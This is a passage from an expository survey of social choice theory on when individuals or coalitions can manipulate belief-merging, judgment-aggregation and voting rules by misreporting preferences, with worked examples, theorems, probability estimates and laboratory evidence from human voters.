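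Everaere and colleagues prove that no single agent can manipulate the drastic-distance operator by any of these measures. The proof for simple counting starts from the fact that a lie can only add support to outcomes the agent dislikes and remove support from outcomes it likes. Suppose a lie raises the share of chosen outcomes that the agent likes. Some disliked outcome must have been winning before the lie, and it has lost no support, so the winning score has not fallen. Some liked outcome must be winning afterwards, and it has gained no support, so the winning score has not risen. Since the winning score is unchanged, every disliked winner still wins and no liked outcome has joined the winners, so the share cannot have increased.

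The protection disappears under a fourth measure, the *Dalal index*, which gives partial credit for outcomes close to one the agent accepts. It takes the smallest number of issues on which a chosen outcome differs from an accepted one, divides it by the total number of issues, and subtracts the result from 1. In the nine-agent vote, a supporter of 111 gets 0 when 000 wins. If that agent names 011 instead, 000 and 011 tie with four votes each, the operator returns both, and the agent's index rises to 2/3. The familiar tactic of voting for a second choice helps here because the agent now prefers some unaccepted outcomes to others.

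### The holiday with a coalition

These results concern single agents. Everaere and colleagues left coalitions for later work and expected positive results for them to be very hard to obtain. Their example shows the difficulty even for the drastic-distance operator.

Marie and Alain both accept 001. If Marie stops supporting 000 and Alain stops supporting 110, each of those has only Pierre's support, while 001 still has two supporters, so the operator returns only 001. Marie and Alain both gain under the "all" and proportional measures, although neither could have gained alone. Alain and Pierre could do the same for 110, and Marie and Pierre for 000.

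The proof for single agents fails here because one member's lie can remove support from an outcome that another member dislikes. Agents can also gain by adding support. Suppose one agent wants X, another wants Y, and two others want Z, so Z wins with two votes. If the first two agents both claim to accept X and Y, all three outcomes tie, and each of these two agents has some chance of getting what it wants.

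This is consistent with the earlier proof that no coalition can make all its members better off under approval voting with all-or-nothing preferences, because that proof assumes a tie-breaking order that always leaves one winner. With a single winner, each agent is either satisfied or not, so the members cannot improve their odds or share a tie. A group that uses simple counting for its joint goal should therefore fix the tie-breaking order before anyone states a goal.

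### What agents gain by narrowing or exaggerating

Marie gained by narrowing her goal, which Everaere and colleagues call *erosion*. The opposite is *dilation*, where an agent claims to accept more outcomes than it does. They prove that dilation never helps under any distance-based operator, by the three main measures. The outcomes an agent truly accepts are already at distance 0, so a wider goal can only bring unwanted outcomes closer.

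When the operator adds up distances, an agent who can gain by the "at least one" or the "all" measure can always do so by eroding its goal to a single outcome that it accepts. For example, Marie could have named only 001, and the operator would have returned only 001. An agent whose true goal already fixes every issue cannot narrow it further, and it cannot manipulate these operators by any of the three measures.

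Other operators are designed to be fair to the agent whose goal is furthest from the result, and these are easier to manipulate. Suppose one agent wants 001 and another wants 111. An operator that first makes the largest distance as small as possible returns 011 and 101, which are each one change away from both goals. If the first agent exaggerates its position by claiming to want 000, the best available compromise is two changes from one stated goal and one from the other. Six outcomes now qualify, including the agent's true goal, 001.

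### Merging graded rankings

One positive result for coalitions requires agents to report more than a formula. In *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*, Chopra, Ghose and Meyer let each source give every outcome a number on a common scale, where lower is better. One of their operators assigns each outcome the worst number any source gave it.

They illustrate the danger of coalitions with an example in which nine robots must choose which area of a planet to explore. Four rank the areas X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, X, Z, and three rank them Z, Y, X. Under a majority-based scheme, X would come first if all reported truthfully, so the last three robots falsely put Y first and get their second choice. If the first, second and third choices are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the worst-number operator would give X and Z a 2 and Y a 1, so Y would come first without any misreporting.

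Chopra and colleagues prove that no coalition can manipulate this operator if a gain means bringing the merged numbers closer to the members' own. Raising the merged number for an outcome moves it away from every member's number. The coalition can lower it only if no outsider gave the worst (highest) number. In that case, the merged number already equals the number some member gave, so lowering it would move it away from that member's number.

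This is a narrow definition of a gain. Suppose one source gives u a 0 and v a 1, while another gives u a 2 and v a 0. The merged numbers are 2 for u and 1 for v, so v comes first because its number is lower. If the first source falsely gives v a 3, u comes first, which that source prefers. Chopra and colleagues' definition still counts this as a loss, because the merged number for v is now further from the source's true number. The theorem therefore protects a group that wants an accurate common ranking better than one that has to choose a goal.

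The operator also doesn't help much with plain formulas. Everaere and colleagues point out that if agents only accept or reject each outcome, it returns the outcomes everyone accepts, or all outcomes if there are none. When goals conflict, it resists manipulation because it doesn't choose between outcomes.

The richer reports bring back another problem, a version of Arrow's theorem that Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016) prove for merging operators in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*. The theorem applies when agents can express a wide enough range of opinions, and the paper shows that plain formulas are too limited to meet that condition.

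### Manipulating the majority methods

*Strategic Majoritarian Voting with Propositional Goals* (Novaro, Grandi and colleagues, 2019) finds that a single agent can manipulate the issue-by-issue voting rules EMaj, TrueMaj and 2sMaj by either narrowing or widening its goal.

Suppose there are two issues and EMaj's quota is 2. One agent wants the first issue accepted, another wants it rejected, and neither cares about the second issue. A third agent wants at least one of the two accepted. Its goal allows 10, 01 and 11, so it contributes 2/3 of a vote to each issue. Each issue gets 5/3 votes in total, and EMaj rejects both. If the third agent narrows its goal by claiming to want the first issue accepted, that issue gets 2 votes and passes.

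Widening works because an agent's vote is divided among the outcomes it accepts. Suppose one agent wants both issues accepted, another wants the second accepted, and a third wants exactly one of them accepted. The first issue gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 votes and passes, as does the second, so the third agent is dissatisfied. If it claims to want *at most* one accepted, it adds 00 (both rejected) to the outcomes it accepts, and its support for each issue falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The first issue then fails and the second still passes, which is an outcome the third agent wanted.

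Novaro and colleagues also examine what happens when agents can use only one kind of connective, along with "not" applied to single issues:

| Method | "And" | "Or" | "Exclusive or" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMaj | Safe | Narrowing can help | Narrowing and widening can help |
| TrueMaj | Safe | Narrowing can help | Narrowing and widening can help |
| 2sMaj | Safe | Safe | Narrowing and widening can help |

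An "and" goal fixes some issues and ignores the rest. The agent already gives its whole vote to the right answer on each issue it cares about, so it can't add support by reporting a different goal. An "or" goal splits the agent's vote between yes and no on an issue, so under EMaj and TrueMaj the agent can gain by reporting a narrower goal. Under 2sMaj, more than half of the outcomes that satisfy "first or second" contain a yes to the first issue, and more than half contain a yes to the second, so the first stage already turns the goal into a full yes vote on both.

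"And" goals also let agents say that they do not care about an issue. In the earlier example, each voter wanted one of three issues accepted and was indifferent to the others. Using yes/no ballots, they rejected all three unless they made deals. EMaj and TrueMaj would accept all three, because each issue gets one full vote and two half votes. 2sMaj would still reject them, because it counts a voter's even split as a no.

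The table covers only single agents, and its safe entries do not extend to coalitions. Suppose one agent wants the first issue accepted, another wants the second accepted, and a third wants both rejected. Under EMaj each issue gets 3/2 votes and fails. If the first two agents both claim to want both issues accepted, each issue gets 2 votes and passes, so both agents gain. All the goals here, including the false ones, are "and" goals. The same misreport works under 2sMaj, and under TrueMaj it turns a tie on each issue into acceptance. Neither agent loses anything, since each adds support only on an issue it doesn't care about.

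### Whether difficult calculations protect the group

An agent might fail to manipulate a rule because it cannot work out which lie to tell. Novaro and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can profitably manipulate EMaj or 2sMaj is *PP-hard* (PP stands for "probabilistic polynomial time"). A typical problem in PP is deciding whether more than half of all the ways to assign true and false to a formula's variables make the formula true. The better-known class NP contains the easier problem of deciding whether at least one of them does. PP includes every problem in NP, so a PP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in either class.

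This is weak protection, because the group has to solve a similar problem just to find the winner. In their 2018 paper, Novaro and colleagues show that finding the winner is PP-hard for EMaj, 2sMaj and a version of TrueMaj that returns a single outcome. One agent is enough to show why. The rule accepts an issue if most of the outcomes that satisfy the agent's formula contain a yes to it, so the group has to compare the number of satisfying outcomes with a yes to the number with a no. If the group can do this, an agent with similar resources can at least test a few promising lies. Hardness also concerns how the work grows with the number of issues, and with three issues there are only eight outcomes to check.

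Finding the plurality winner is also harder when agents use formulas, because the group must search for an outcome that satisfies as many agents as possible instead of just counting ballots. A program can do this by binary search, first checking whether any outcome satisfies at least half the agents, then narrowing the range after each check. Each check is an NP problem, but the program needs only a few. Novaro and colleagues show that the task is complete for the class of problems solvable in this way.

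### When the issues depend on one another

So far every combination of answers has been possible. In *judgment aggregation*, agents judge propositions that may be logically connected, and each agent must give a complete and consistent set of answers. In terms of goals, each agent accepts exactly one outcome, but some outcomes are logically impossible.

In an example that Dietrich and List use, a university will give a candidate tenure if and only if the candidate is good at both teaching and research. Three committee members disagree:

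| Member | Good at teaching | Good at research | Deserves tenure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict the university's rule. If the committee voted only on teaching and research and derived the answer on tenure, that answer would be yes, but if it voted only on tenure, the answer would be no.

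Suppose the members care only about the tenure decision. If the committee votes on teaching and research, member 3 can vote against the candidate's research as well as the teaching. Research then loses two to one, and the candidate is denied tenure. Member 2 could do the same with teaching. Members can't gain by misreporting their judgments if the committee votes on tenure directly. Dietrich and List prove that if members vote in the way that serves them best, both procedures lead to the same tenure decision. If members instead care only about the committee's judgments on teaching and research, they have no incentive to misreport their own.

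Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if an agent who disagrees with the group about some proposition can change the group's answer to their own by giving false answers. Their main theorem is that, if agents may hold any consistent and complete set of judgments, a rule prevents this kind of manipulation exactly when (1) the group's answer on each proposition depends only on the agents' answers to that proposition, and (2) extra support never turns acceptance into rejection. Deriving the answer on tenure from the other answers violates the first condition.

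A second theorem shows how restrictive this requirement is when chains of logical implication link all the propositions, as in the tenure case. Dictatorships are then the only safe rules that give complete and consistent answers without fixing any answer in advance. If the issues are not linked, a majority vote on each one meets all the requirements. A group choosing a plan can therefore safely vote by majority on separate features if the features can be combined freely. As Dietrich and List note, weaker links between propositions can also allow rules that are not dictatorships. Suppose a budget allows any two of three projects but not all three. Majority votes on each project could approve all three. Requiring more than two-thirds support for each project prevents this, because each agent can back at most two, and the vote is still safe.

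These results assume that agents want the group's answers to match their own. Dietrich and List point out that this may not hold when the answers express beliefs. The owner of an oil company may believe that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet and still want the group to deny it, because accepting it would mean higher taxes. Dietrich and List find the assumption more plausible when the answers express desires. It therefore suits joint goals better than the factual questions they developed the theory for.

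### Three agents can do what two cannot

Dietrich and List's theorems cover only single agents. In *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, Novaro and Endriss (2016) extend the analysis to coalitions. They assume that an agent wants the result to differ from its own judgments on as few propositions as possible.

If a rule is safe from manipulation by individuals, treats propositions alike and has no bias towards yes or no, then two agents acting together cannot manipulate it either. On issues where the two agree, both already vote for what they want. On issues where they disagree, any change that pleases one displeases the other, so they cannot both gain.

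With three agents this argument fails. Botan and colleagues give an example with five agents and three issues, using majority voting:

| Agent | Truthful vote | Vote in the coalition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 011 | 111 |
| 2 | 101 | 111 |
| 3 | 110 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 |
| 5 | 000 | 000 |
| Result | 000 | 111 |

The truthful result is wrong on two issues for each of the first three agents. The new result is wrong on only one, because each of them gives up one issue and gains two. Botan and colleagues show that coalitions can use this kind of trade to manipulate almost every rule that accepts an issue when enough agents support it. With more than three agents and at least three unconnected issues, the only exceptions are the rules that always accept or always reject everything. With exactly three agents, majority voting is also an exception.

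That last exception depends on agents counting every issue equally. The three club members in the earlier example did not, so they all gained by voting for nobody. If they had simply counted disagreements, as Botan and colleagues do, an empty club would have been worse for everyone.

The coalition of three is also unstable. If agent 1 returns to its truthful vote while the others keep their promise, the result is 011, exactly what agent 1 wants. The other two have the same incentive to defect. If agents 1 and 2 both return to their truthful votes, the result is 001, which is the opposite of what agent 3 wants on every issue. Botan and colleagues prove that the rules that no single agent can manipulate are also safe from coalitions of any size, if we ignore plans that some member would gain by abandoning.

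Plurality voting over whole outcomes gives the same three agents the same opportunity to manipulate, but none of them gains by defecting. Their truthful votes go to three different outcomes, so 000 wins with two votes. If they all vote for 111, it wins by three votes to two. If one of them then goes back to its own goal, 111 and 000 tie, and the tie-break either changes nothing or brings back the result the coalition wanted to avoid. So issue-by-issue voting does not prevent coalitions from forming, but it can make them harder to hold together. It does not have this effect when members trade support on issues they don't care about, because they lose nothing by keeping the agreement.

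### Plurality over arguments

Agents may also vote on the arguments for a decision. In Rahwan and Tohmé's *Judgement Aggregation Over Conflicting Arguments*, each agent labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. An agent must accept an argument if it rejects all of that argument's defeaters, and may reject an argument only if it accepts at least one of its defeaters. *Argument-wise plurality* then gives each argument its most common label.

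In one example, three detectives consider a murder suspect. A witness reports seeing someone dressed like the suspect at the scene. This account conflicts with evidence that the suspect was at a party, and it would also defeat the presumption of innocence. One detective believes the party evidence and two believe the witness, so the group accepts the witness's account and rejects the other two arguments.

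The result is consistent here, but as in the tenure problem, agents who are each consistent can produce an inconsistent group verdict. In another of Rahwan and Tohmé's examples, three agents each label four arguments consistently, but the group verdict rejects all four even though no accepted argument is left to defeat any of them.

Rahwan and Tohmé prove that argument-wise plurality is strategy-proof for an agent who cares about a particular set of arguments and is satisfied only if the group labels all of them as it does. Changing its label for one of those arguments can only take a vote away from the label it wants. The theorem does not cover coalitions, and agents who care about different arguments can trade labels just as they can trade issues. Suppose there are three agents, and two of them each want a different argument accepted. The two arguments belong to unrelated disputes, and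 everyone except the agent who wants an argument accepted rejects it. If those two agents both accept both arguments, each argument gets two votes out of three and the group accepts it.

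## How often a coalition can succeed

The manipulation test determines whether a coalition can succeed under plurality for a given goal profile by comparing the agents who prefer a rival with those who voted for the winner. How often manipulable profiles arise depends on which profiles are likely. Estimates for plurality range from almost never to almost always, mostly because researchers assume different distributions of preferences.

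### Preferences drawn at random

The simplest assumption is *Impartial Culture*, under which each agent independently draws a ranking of the goals and every ranking is equally likely. Three goals have six possible rankings, so each ranking has probability 1/6.

In 1996 Kim and Roush showed that under this assumption the manipulable share of profiles tends to 1 as the group grows. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) recall in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* that the result covers plurality and every other scoring rule except the veto rule, under which the goal with the fewest last places wins. The test explains why it holds for plurality. With n agents and m goals, each goal gets about n/m votes, while about n/2 agents prefer any given rival to the winner. With three or more goals, n/2 exceeds n/m, and random variation in these counts is only of order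 √n, so it rarely closes the gap when n is large.

With three agents, three goals and the alphabetical tie-break, someone can manipulate the vote in one profile in six. If two agents share a favourite, it wins and nobody can change that. All three favourites differ with probability 2/9, and A then wins on the tie-break. Someone can overturn A unless both other agents rank it second, which has probability 1/4. The manipulable share is therefore 2/9 × 3/4 = 1/6. For nine agents, the same calculation gives about 39%.

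Hardly anyone thinks Impartial Culture is realistic. It favours no goal, so large groups are almost evenly divided. Pritchard and Wilson acknowledge the criticism but use the model because they wanted to study cases where manipulation is likely, and narrow margins make it easy. De Panafieu and colleagues note that many researchers treat the model as a worst case.

*Impartial Anonymous Culture*, the model that overstates the rate of spoilers in real elections, makes every division of the agents among the rankings equally likely. With 100 agents and two goals, for example, a 100–0 split is as likely as a 50–50 split, whereas under Impartial Culture the split nearly always falls between 60–40 and 40–60.

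Lepelley and Mbih's figure for plurality with three goals in a large group is 29.17%, and *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* arrives at the same number by a different method. It also gives shares for longer lists:

| Rule | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 29.17% | 87.28% | 99.51% |
| Borda | 50.25% | 95.65% | 99.76% |
| Veto | 51.85% | 87.13% | 97.15% |

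Much of the jump from three goals to four comes from the model, Impartial Anonymous Culture, so it doesn't show that adding a fourth goal to a real vote triples the danger. A goal with more than half of the votes is safe from every coalition. The model produces such a goal in 9/16 of profiles, or 56%, with three goals, but in only about 2% with four. With four goals, each goal's score is the sum of the shares of six rankings out of 24, instead of two out of six, and the high and low shares tend to cancel. Impartial Anonymous Culture with four goals is therefore a model of closely divided groups, much like Impartial Culture.

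### One ranking with extra support

In both models, one goal is more popular than another only by chance, but real groups often have a favourite. In 2025 Durand studied a model called the *Perturbed Culture*, which adds only a favourite. Each agent adopts the same fixed ranking with probability t, and otherwise draws a ranking at random. At t = 0 this is Impartial Culture, and at t = 1 all agents have the same ranking.

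Call the top goal in the favoured ranking X. In a large group, the random variation is small, so one can work with the expected shares:

1. A share t of the agents hold the favoured ranking and vote for X. The remaining 1 − t divide their first choices equally among the m goals, which gives X another (1 − t)/m. X therefore wins with a score of t + (1 − t)/m.
2. Only agents who drew their ranking at random can prefer a rival c to X, and half of them do. The largest possible coalition for c is therefore (1 − t)/2.
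3. The coalition succeeds if (1 − t)/2 > t + (1 − t)/m.
4. Multiplying by 2m gives m(1 − t) > 2mt + 2(1 − t), which rearranges to m − 2 > t(3m − 2).

So a coalition can manipulate the vote when t is below (m − 2)/(3m − 2). This threshold is 1/7 for three goals and 1/5 for four, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of goals grows. With three goals and t = 0.1, X gets 40% of the votes and 45% of the agents prefer a given rival to X, so the coalition wins. At t = 0.2, X gets about 47% and the coalition has only 40%, so it fails.

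The threshold rises with the number of goals. When there are more goals, the first choices of the agents with random preferences are split among more of them, so X gets fewer votes, but half of those agents still prefer any given rival to X. With two goals the threshold is zero, which is consistent with plurality being safe from manipulation in that case.

As the group grows, the manipulable share goes to 1 below the threshold and to 0 above it. Durand compares this to a phase transition in physics, such as a magnet losing its magnetism above a certain temperature. The share approaches its limit exponentially fast, but more slowly when t is near the threshold, and for a committee of nine it may still be far from that limit. Durand's simulations suggest that at the threshold the limit is between 0 and 1, but nobody has yet calculated its value.

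When t is above zero, a majority prefers X to each rival, so in a large group X is the Condorcet winner and plurality elects it. Every successful coalition in this model therefore defeats a Condorcet winner, as the six C supporters did in the 100-agent vote.

### Thresholds for other rules

In 2026 Durand worked out the thresholds for the other standard rules that use rankings. A lower threshold is better, since a small tilt towards one ranking is then enough to protect the group. The table gives some of them as percentages:

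| Rule | 3 goals | 5 goals | 10 goals | Limit for long lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round system | 0 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 20 |
| Maximin, Ranked Pairs, Schulze | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Baldwin, Kemeny | 14.3 | 20 | 22.9 | 25 |
| Black | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Plurality | 14.3 | 23.1 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
| Borda | 25 | 50 | 72.7 | 100 |
| Veto | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

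(Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the goal with the lowest Borda score. Kemeny's picks the group ranking that disagrees least with the agents' rankings and takes its top goal. Black's elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.)

Plurality resists manipulation fairly well with three goals but poorly with many. Durand shows that any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has a threshold of at most 25%. Plurality's threshold exceeds 25% when there are more than six goals.

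Maximin, which scores each goal by its worst head-to-head result, matches plurality exactly when there are three goals. A coalition that wants c to win can weaken X by ranking another goal d above it, but agents who prefer X to both c and d still support X. Those agents make up t + (1 − t)/3 of the group, and the coalition makes up (1 − t)/2. This is the plurality comparison for three goals, and under Maximin it stays the same however many goals there are.

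Instant-runoff voting has a threshold of zero. To replace X with c, a coalition must get X eliminated in some round while c is still in the contest. Suppose k goals remain in that round. The agents who like X best among those k prefer it to c, so none of them is in the coalition, and X keeps all their votes. Its share is at least t + (1 − t)/k, which is above the average of 1/k, so X can't have the lowest score and isn't eliminated. Durand calls a goal a *Super Condorcet Winner* if it has an above-average share of first choices in every set of two or more goals that includes it. If there is one, instant-runoff voting elects it, and no coalition can change the result.

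Coalitions can still manipulate instant-runoff and the two-round system when preferences are evenly spread. De Panafieu and colleagues calculate that, in large groups under Impartial Culture, a coalition can manipulate instant-runoff in about 17% of cases with three goals, 50% with five and 96% with 14. For the two-round system, the share reaches 100% with only four goals.

Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* gives an example in which a coalition can manipulate instant-runoff voting. Of 100 voters, 45 rank the options A, B, C; 40 rank them B, C, A; and 15 rank them C, A, B. Instant-runoff eliminates C, whose votes go to A, and A wins. If the 40 B supporters put C first instead, C wins outright with 55 votes, and they prefer C to A. Plurality also elects A from the original rankings, and the same 40 voters can make C win in the same way.

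### Film ratings and elections

Durand tested the thresholds on two collections of real preferences. The first comes from Netflix users' ratings of films, with each film treated as a candidate. It has 2,243 basic profiles, each with 3 to 11 films and 1,000 to 91,880 users. Users often gave several films the same rating, so Durand broke ties at random and made five versions of each profile, 11,215 in all. The second, from the organisation FairVote, covers 162 political elections, each with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters. Most of these voters ranked only some of the candidates, so Durand completed their rankings at random, making 62 versions of each election, or 10,044 profiles in all.

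For each profile and each rule, a program found the sincere winner and then looked for a coalition that could get a winner it preferred by voting insincerely. According to Nokia's summary of an earlier round of this work, plurality was manipulable in more than 80% of the Netflix elections, the two-round system in more than 40%, and instant-runoff in fewer than 5%. The political elections were considerably less manipulable on average. In about 96% of profiles in both collections, no coalition could manipulate instant-runoff, and nearly all of those profiles had a Super Condorcet Winner.

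I would not assume that the 80% figure applies to a committee's vote on goals. People who rate films are not trying to agree on one, and a set of popular films may well divide opinion more evenly than a set of proposals in which one is plainly stronger. The political data could make coalitions look larger than they are. A voter who ranked neither the winner nor a given rival may have been indifferent between them, but random completion makes that voter a potential recruit half the time.

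The comparison between rules is more convincing than the absolute figures. The thresholds depend only on the number of candidates, and Durand fitted nothing to the data, but with five candidates they put most of the rules in nearly the right order in both collections. They also predict how the order changes as candidates are added. In the Netflix data, plurality is level with Maximin and Baldwin at three candidates, then falls behind both and eventually behind Black. The two-round system should become worse than Maximin after nine candidates; in the data, this happened at seven or eight.

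The model went wrong for four rules:

- Coombs's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places, was always more manipulable than predicted.
- Bucklin's rule, which compares candidates by their median position, did worse than predicted with three candidates and better with more.
- The veto rule and Kim and Roush's own rule, which eliminates candidates with more last places than average, had almost the same manipulable share, although their thresholds differ. With few candidates, both did better than predicted.

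Durand attributes most of this to the lower end of the rankings. The favoured ranking gives extra last places to just one candidate, so the strongest candidate gets as many last places as those in the middle, though one would expect a popular candidate to get fewer. The flaw matters less for plurality, which counts only first places.

In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) tested eight voting rules on simulated elections from three sources and reached similar conclusions about plurality and instant-runoff. Instant-runoff was the least vulnerable to strategic voting in general. Plurality was the most vulnerable to "compromising", which means giving extra support to a less preferred option that has a better chance of winning, as the C supporters did in the nine-agent vote.

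Approval voting was among the most vulnerable rules overall in these simulations, where voters' preferences were finer than simply accepting or rejecting each goal. The percentages for plurality also depend on these finer preferences, and would all be zero if each agent accepted exactly one goal.

### Coalitions of limited size

A profile counts as manipulable regardless of how many agents the coalition needs. A coalition of two is much easier to organise than one of two thousand, so it is useful to know the size of the smallest coalition that can succeed.

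Under plurality, the smallest coalition that can manipulate the vote is roughly as large as the winner's lead over the runner-up. Pritchard and Wilson derive how this lead varies under Impartial Culture, and it is typically of order √n for n agents. With three goals, their formula gives an average of about half of √n, which is around 5 agents in a group of 100 and 49 in a group of 10,000. A larger group therefore needs a bigger coalition, but a much smaller share of the group.

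In 2023 Lirong Xia asked how likely a coalition is to succeed if only B agents can take part. Durand reports that for many standard rules under Impartial Culture, the probability grows in proportion to B divided by √n, until it levels off near its maximum. Under plurality, this happens because the lead is spread over a range of about √n votes, and the coalition succeeds only when the lead is smaller than about B. With three goals and 10,000 agents, one agent could change the result about 1.5% of the time and a coalition of ten about 14% of the time. With a million agents, a coalition of ten's chance falls to about 1.5%.

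Kim and Roush show that as the group grows, it becomes nearly certain that *some* coalition could succeed, while Xia shows, for the same model, that it becomes ever less likely that a coalition of fixed size could. Durand adds that Xia's formula can't be used to rank the rules, because so many of them have the same rate of growth.

The lead's √n growth also depends on the group being evenly divided among the rankings. If one ranking has extra support, the lead grows in proportion to n. For example, with 10,000 agents, three goals and t = 0.1, X gets about 4,000 votes and each rival about 3,000. The profile is manipulable because about 4,500 agents prefer a given rival to X. But the rival needs about 1,000 more votes, which can come only from the roughly 1,500 agents who voted for the third goal and like X least. About two-thirds of them would have to join the coalition. Under Impartial Culture,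 a coalition in a group of the same size would need 49 such agents on average.

### Finding the right ballots

A coalition also has to work out how to vote, which is very easy under plurality. With m goals, there are only m − 1 rivals to the winner to test. If a rival c passes the test, everyone who prefers c to the winner votes for c.

Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007), in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, showed that if some voters have more votes than others, other rules can be much harder to manipulate than plurality, even with few candidates. Under the veto rule, for example, finding a manipulation is NP-hard with only three candidates. Plurality remains easy to manipulate because coalition members with more votes still just vote for c.

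Suppose a coalition wants c to win under the veto rule and must place at least 11 vetoes on A and 11 on B. Its members have 3, 5, 6 and 8 vetoes, and each must use all of them on one goal. The coalition succeeds if the members with 3 and 8 veto A and the members with 5 and 6 veto B. If the members instead have 3, 5, 6 and 10 vetoes and need 12 on each goal, they have enough in total, but no way of splitting the members between A and B works. With four members, every split can be checked by hand. Each additional member doubles the number of splits, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

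*Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) surveys voting rules for which finding the winner is easy but finding a manipulation is NP-hard, even when every vote counts the same and the coalition has a small fixed size. For instant-runoff, finding a manipulation is hard even for one agent.

It is doubtful that this gives much protection. According to de Panafieu and colleagues, the best exact method for a coalition under instant-runoff takes a number of steps that grows with m! × n. Since m! is about 2.4 quintillion with 20 goals but only 120 with five, a group choosing among five goals can't rely on the difficulty of the computation to prevent manipulation. Durand's tests also suggest that the protection is weak. They included several rules for which even finding the winner is NP-hard, and the program still determined whether nearly every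 profile was manipulable. It did worst on Dodgson's rule, which elects the candidate that needs the fewest swaps in the voters' rankings to become the Condorcet winner, but left only about 5% of profiles undecided.

The same voting rule can be easy or hard to manipulate depending on what the group does with its votes. *Strategic Voting in the Context of Negotiating Teams* (Schmerler and Hazon, 2021) studies a team that votes on a common ranking and then bargains with another party. The final agreement depends on the team's whole ranking and on what the other side wants, so a member may gain by moving an option the team was never going to put first. For a single manipulator, a fast method finds a manipulation under any scoring rule. For a coalition, finding one remains easy if each member approves a fixed number of options, as in plurality, where each approves one. It is hard under the Borda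 rule, but when a coalition of a given size could succeed, a fast method finds a plan that needs at most one extra member.

### Opportunities and attempts

All these studies assume that a coalition knows everyone's preferences and that its members do exactly what the plan requires. Under plurality the plan is simple, so coordination may be a smaller obstacle than information. The votes that need the fewest manipulators are often those where it is hardest to work out what the manipulators should do. In the evenly divided group of 10,000, for example, the average lead was 49 votes, about half a percentage point. A poll accurate to within one point could not reliably show which goal was ahead, let alone which rival the agents should unite behind.

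Pritchard and Wilson point out that the calculations also leave out any response from the other agents. Under Impartial Anonymous Culture with three goals, a coalition could make the runner-up win in 24.65% of profiles and the last-placed goal win in 15.63%. At least one of these is possible in 29.17% of profiles, so both are possible in about 11%, as they are in the nine-agent vote. With five goals, a coalition could make even the last-placed goal win in 98% of profiles, so knowing that a coalition exists barely helps predict which goal the group would end up with.

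For large electorates, de Panafieu and colleagues prefer to interpret the manipulable share as how often sincere voters would have regrets after the count. Nokia is more worried about manipulation planned in advance when the voters are software, such as robots from different companies deciding what to do with an obstacle in a shared warehouse. Such agents may have the computing power to look for a manipulation before every vote, but they would still need to know or guess how the others were going to vote.

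## Evidence from human voters

A coalition that could change the joint goal may never form. Its members have to notice the opportunity, agree on an alternative to the winning goal and trust one another to vote for it. Researchers have tested whether people do this in laboratory experiments, where they can use payments to give participants a reason to prefer particular outcomes, and in real elections, where they have to infer what the voters wanted.

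### A split majority in the laboratory

In 1993 Robert Forsythe, Roger Myerson, Thomas Rietz and Robert Weber published an experiment about a majority that dislikes one candidate but disagrees about who should beat it. They divided 28 people into two groups of 14, and each group held a plurality election among A, B and C. Each person's pay depended on their assigned role and on who won:

| Number of voters | If A wins | If B wins | If C wins |
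| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (A supporters) | $1.20 | $0.90 | $0.20 |
| 4 (B supporters) | $0.90 | $1.20 | $0.20 |
| 6 (C supporters) | $0.40 | $0.40 | $1.40 |

All the voters knew these payoffs. If everyone votes sincerely, C wins with 6 votes to 4 each for A and B, although eight of the 14 voters prefer both A and B to C, which makes C the Condorcet loser. If three B supporters vote for A instead, A beats C by 7 to 6 and those three each earn $0.90 instead of $0.20. But three A supporters could instead vote for B, and the payoffs favour neither plan.

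The experimenters reshuffled the groups and roles after every election, so nobody could rely on an understanding with the same partners. C won 42 of the 48 elections in this session, according to figures in Kuzmics and Rodenburger's later analysis of the data.

The A and B supporters were willing to compromise, but they had no common target. About 42% of their votes went to the other side's favourite, so sincere voting does not explain this result. They switched in both directions, and the switches largely cancelled out. If all eight majority voters had tossed a coin between A and B, C would still have won about 82% of the time.

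Kuzmics and Rodenburger show that equilibrium theory predicts roughly this behaviour when nothing distinguishes A from B. In the relevant equilibrium, each majority voter votes for their own favourite with a probability of about 66%. If the others did so more often, an individual would do better to switch, and if they did so less often, to stay put. The observed figure was 57%. Kuzmics and Rodenburger can explain the gap by assuming that participants disliked risk, or that they cared about coordinating for its own sake and not only about the money.

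In another session, each group took a non-binding poll before it voted. C's victories fell from 42 in 48 elections to 16. The poll mattered because it usually put either A or B ahead:

| Poll result | Elections | Won by A | Won by B | Won by C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ahead of B | 24 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| B ahead of A | 13 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| A and B level | 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Participants already knew everyone's preferences, so the poll served only to show the majority which candidate to unite behind. When it failed to do that, C nearly always won. This gives C's supporters a reason to answer the poll untruthfully. If A is about to lead B by one in the poll, a C supporter can name B and produce a tie.

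### Groups with a history

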